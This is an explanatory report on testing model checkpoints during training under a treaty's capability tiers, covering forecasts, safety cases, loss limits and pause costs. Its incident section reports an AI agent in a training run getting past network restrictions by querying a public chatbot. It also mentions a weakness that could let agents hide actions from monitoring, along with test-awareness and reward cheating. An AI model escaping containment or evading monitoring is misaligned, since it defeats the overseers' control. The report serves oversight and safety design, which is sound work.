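The errors were smaller within the team's own training runs. Ge and colleagues trained two series of models on different data mixes and included the first 50,000 steps of both in fitting the weights. For checkpoints from these runs, they report a squared error equivalent to an error of about 1 point.

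The method converts a checkpoint's losses into a score for that same checkpoint, so to predict the score on day 100, a developer would also have to predict the losses on day 100. A treaty body could still use the method to estimate an ability from a short text, 550 examples in this case, when the full test is slow or expensive.

Patel's extrapolation is still the longest in these studies of partial training, reaching about 18 times as much training. All these results come from ordinary tests of models far smaller than the hypothetical run's trillion parameters. Nobody appears to have published similar results for dangerous abilities.

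### Why a checkpoint looks weaker than the finished model

The learning rate, which sets how much the training software changes the parameters at each step, explains part of the gap. Developers usually keep it fairly high for most of the run and lower it towards the end, and the loss falls as the parameters settle. Hoffmann's team noted in 2022 that a model partway through a long schedule had a higher loss than one trained on the same amount of data with a schedule designed to end there. The switch to better data often comes in the same final phase.

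A developer can measure much of this gain in advance by copying the checkpoint and training the copy briefly on the final data mix while lowering the learning rate. It then tests the result while the main run continues. If each branch took 2% of the run's computation, four would add a substantial 8%, but the developer would no longer have to guess at this part of the gain.

The checkpoint also lacks post-training, the effect of which is hard to predict from the base model. In scores that Ge and colleagues collected for open models, post-training raised Qwen2-7B from 74% to 87% on GSM8K but left it at about 70% on MMLU. On BBH, a post-trained version of Yi-6B scored 31%, down from the base model's 45%. These models came out before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning, so the gains can be much larger now. The developer could give a copy of the checkpoint a short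 version of the planned post-training, then estimate from its results with earlier models how much the full version would add.

Weak elicitation can hide a checkpoint's abilities, as the gap between Astra's scores with two harnesses showed. Testers may also fail to look for the right behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi argued that no team of testers can elicit everything that internet users eventually will, so developers should set their thresholds with a safety margin. During a run, the developer can at least rerun the tests on an older model whose abilities are now better known and see how much the tests miss.

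Finally, training may continue while a checkpoint is being tested. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to concluding that it was. If a developer saved a checkpoint on day 60 and needed 25 days to judge it, the model in training would by then have had 42% more computation than the checkpoint. The developer should therefore compare the threshold with the score it expects the model in training to reach by the day the results are due.

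An invented example shows how these corrections add up. A checkpoint scores 150, which is 20 points below the higher tier.

| Correction | Expected gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of pre-training | 5 | 1 |
| Lower learning rate and final data | 3 | 2 |
| Post-training | 6 | 3 |
| Better elicitation | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 4.2 |

The expected final score is 166, and the chance of reaching 170 is about 17%. The developer should declare the higher tier even though the checkpoint's score is far below it. These corrections estimate real gains, so the developer shouldn't add another margin. The total assumes that the errors are independent, but they may not be, since better post-training and better tools can reinforce each other.

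### An incident during training

Even a perfectly timed capability test would not have prevented an AI agent from getting past network restrictions during a training run at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. The agent was working on a task that required it to search for information. It was supposed to have only an offline copy of the web, but it sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

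OpenAI had set itself a much shorter deadline a month earlier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, OpenAI expected its teams to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

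OpenAI called the September incident much less severe than some earlier ones, but treated it as important because it was the first since the company strengthened its security after the Hugging Face attack. The company abandoned the model involved and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training had already penalised the behaviour, so OpenAI could not rely on the reward signal alone to prevent it.

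OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop research workloads from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch.

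Faster shutdowns help only if somebody notices the problem. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

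The incident means that a treaty's tier-based duties have to apply during training, not only after it. It also shows that risk depends on the type of training. In pre-training, a model only predicts text, so the main danger is theft. In reinforcement learning, it may run code and use tools, so checkpoint tests every ten days can't replace continuous monitoring.

### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that the practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended it to the development of AI models, including training.

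Eight days after the September incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

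The argument would cover how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, contains it, and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the details. Developers would check training data for tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. They would also test the safeguards by using checkpoints from the run to attack the containment and find gaps.

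卜's Chinese-language report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI would review the safety case for a training run. A member of another team would write a dissenting report, identifying flaws in the safety case and independently assessing the risk, and the training team would have to respond. The reviewers would include the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader, each of whom could veto the run. An unanswered priority alert would pause the run automatically. OpenAI would also be ready to pause every affected run immediately if someone found a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

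This last provision addresses the September incident. OpenAI already had a safety case for that run, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption, and OpenAI stopped the other runs too.

A treaty could treat the declared tier as another such assumption. If a developer justifies its containment by saying that the model will stay below Critical, and a checkpoint raises the estimated chance of Critical from 5% to 18%, the argument for continuing no longer holds. In the published accounts, OpenAI's guidelines don't treat the tier this way. They also cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's executives hold the vetoes, although auditors and an internal oversight committee would have access to the case. An outside body would probably want to see the dissenting report as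 well, since it could show where the developer's staff doubted the forecast.

OpenAI has since put at least part of the proposal into practice. In November, it said it had introduced safety cases, required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and conducted frontier training without live internet access. It acknowledged that the requirements slow its releases.

### A limit on loss

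OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a simpler trigger on 22 November. Developers would agree not to train past a threshold based on loss and other measurements until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives figures that OpenAI measured on its internal code.

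| Loss | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, which OpenAI expects but has not yet seen |

A developer could check the loss against such a limit within hours at every checkpoint, which isn't possible with any test of dangerous abilities. The loss also changes gradually, so the developer would usually see the limit coming. But the developer would have to allow for the learning rate, because lowering it could take the loss from 0.71 to below a limit of 0.70. The run might therefore have to stop before the measured loss reaches the limit.

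Because loss doesn't reflect the gains from reasoning, a developer could also stop pre-training at 0.71 and still build a far more capable system with reinforcement learning. The figures are from one company's models, chosen after the fact, so they don't establish that another developer's model would gain the same abilities at the same loss. A loss limit could give an early warning during pre-training, but the tier would still depend on capability tests.

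### What a pause costs

A developer that pauses a run can restart from its last checkpoint, so the direct cost is idle hardware. At a hypothetical price of \$2 per chip-hour, the 50,000 chips in the example run would cost \$2.4 million a day. An 11-day pause, as long as the gap between the September incident and OpenAI's restart, would cost about \$26 million, less whatever the developer saved by using the chips for other work.

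The indirect burden can be larger. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's tighter security standards required substantial engineering and caused significant costs and delays to its research. A treaty could at least reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing by applying the same rule to everyone.

Late discovery can waste more hardware time than a pause. If a developer had to abandon a model on day 90, it would lose \$216 million of computation at the same price. The greater danger is that somebody steals the model, or that it causes damage, while it has only the lower tier's protection. If that danger amounts to a 1% chance of \$100 billion in damage, the expected harm is \$1 billion. A 25-day pause for expert tests costs \$60 million. If the pause would prevent that harm, it is worthwhile when the chance that the model has reached the higher tier is above 6%. For a three-day test, the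 threshold is 0.7%. Faster tests would therefore let a treaty require pauses on much weaker evidence.

More frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If each of ten tests has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating the higher tier, and their errors are independent, about 40% of runs that belong in the lower tier would have at least one false alarm. A treaty could limit the disruption by requiring a quick retest first, and a long pause only if the retest confirms the result.

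The developer may not have to stop all work. While its largest planned run was on hold in August, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations to check its safeguards. A developer whose checkpoint gave an unclear result could likewise suspend work with tools and continue pre-training under the higher tier's security. If it lacked that security, it would have to stop pre-training too, because further training would make the model more valuable to a thief.

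Even a complete pause in training leaves existing checkpoints open to theft. If the tests show that a model has already reached the higher tier, the developer has to secure every saved copy, including the ones it sent to testers, before it decides whether to resume.
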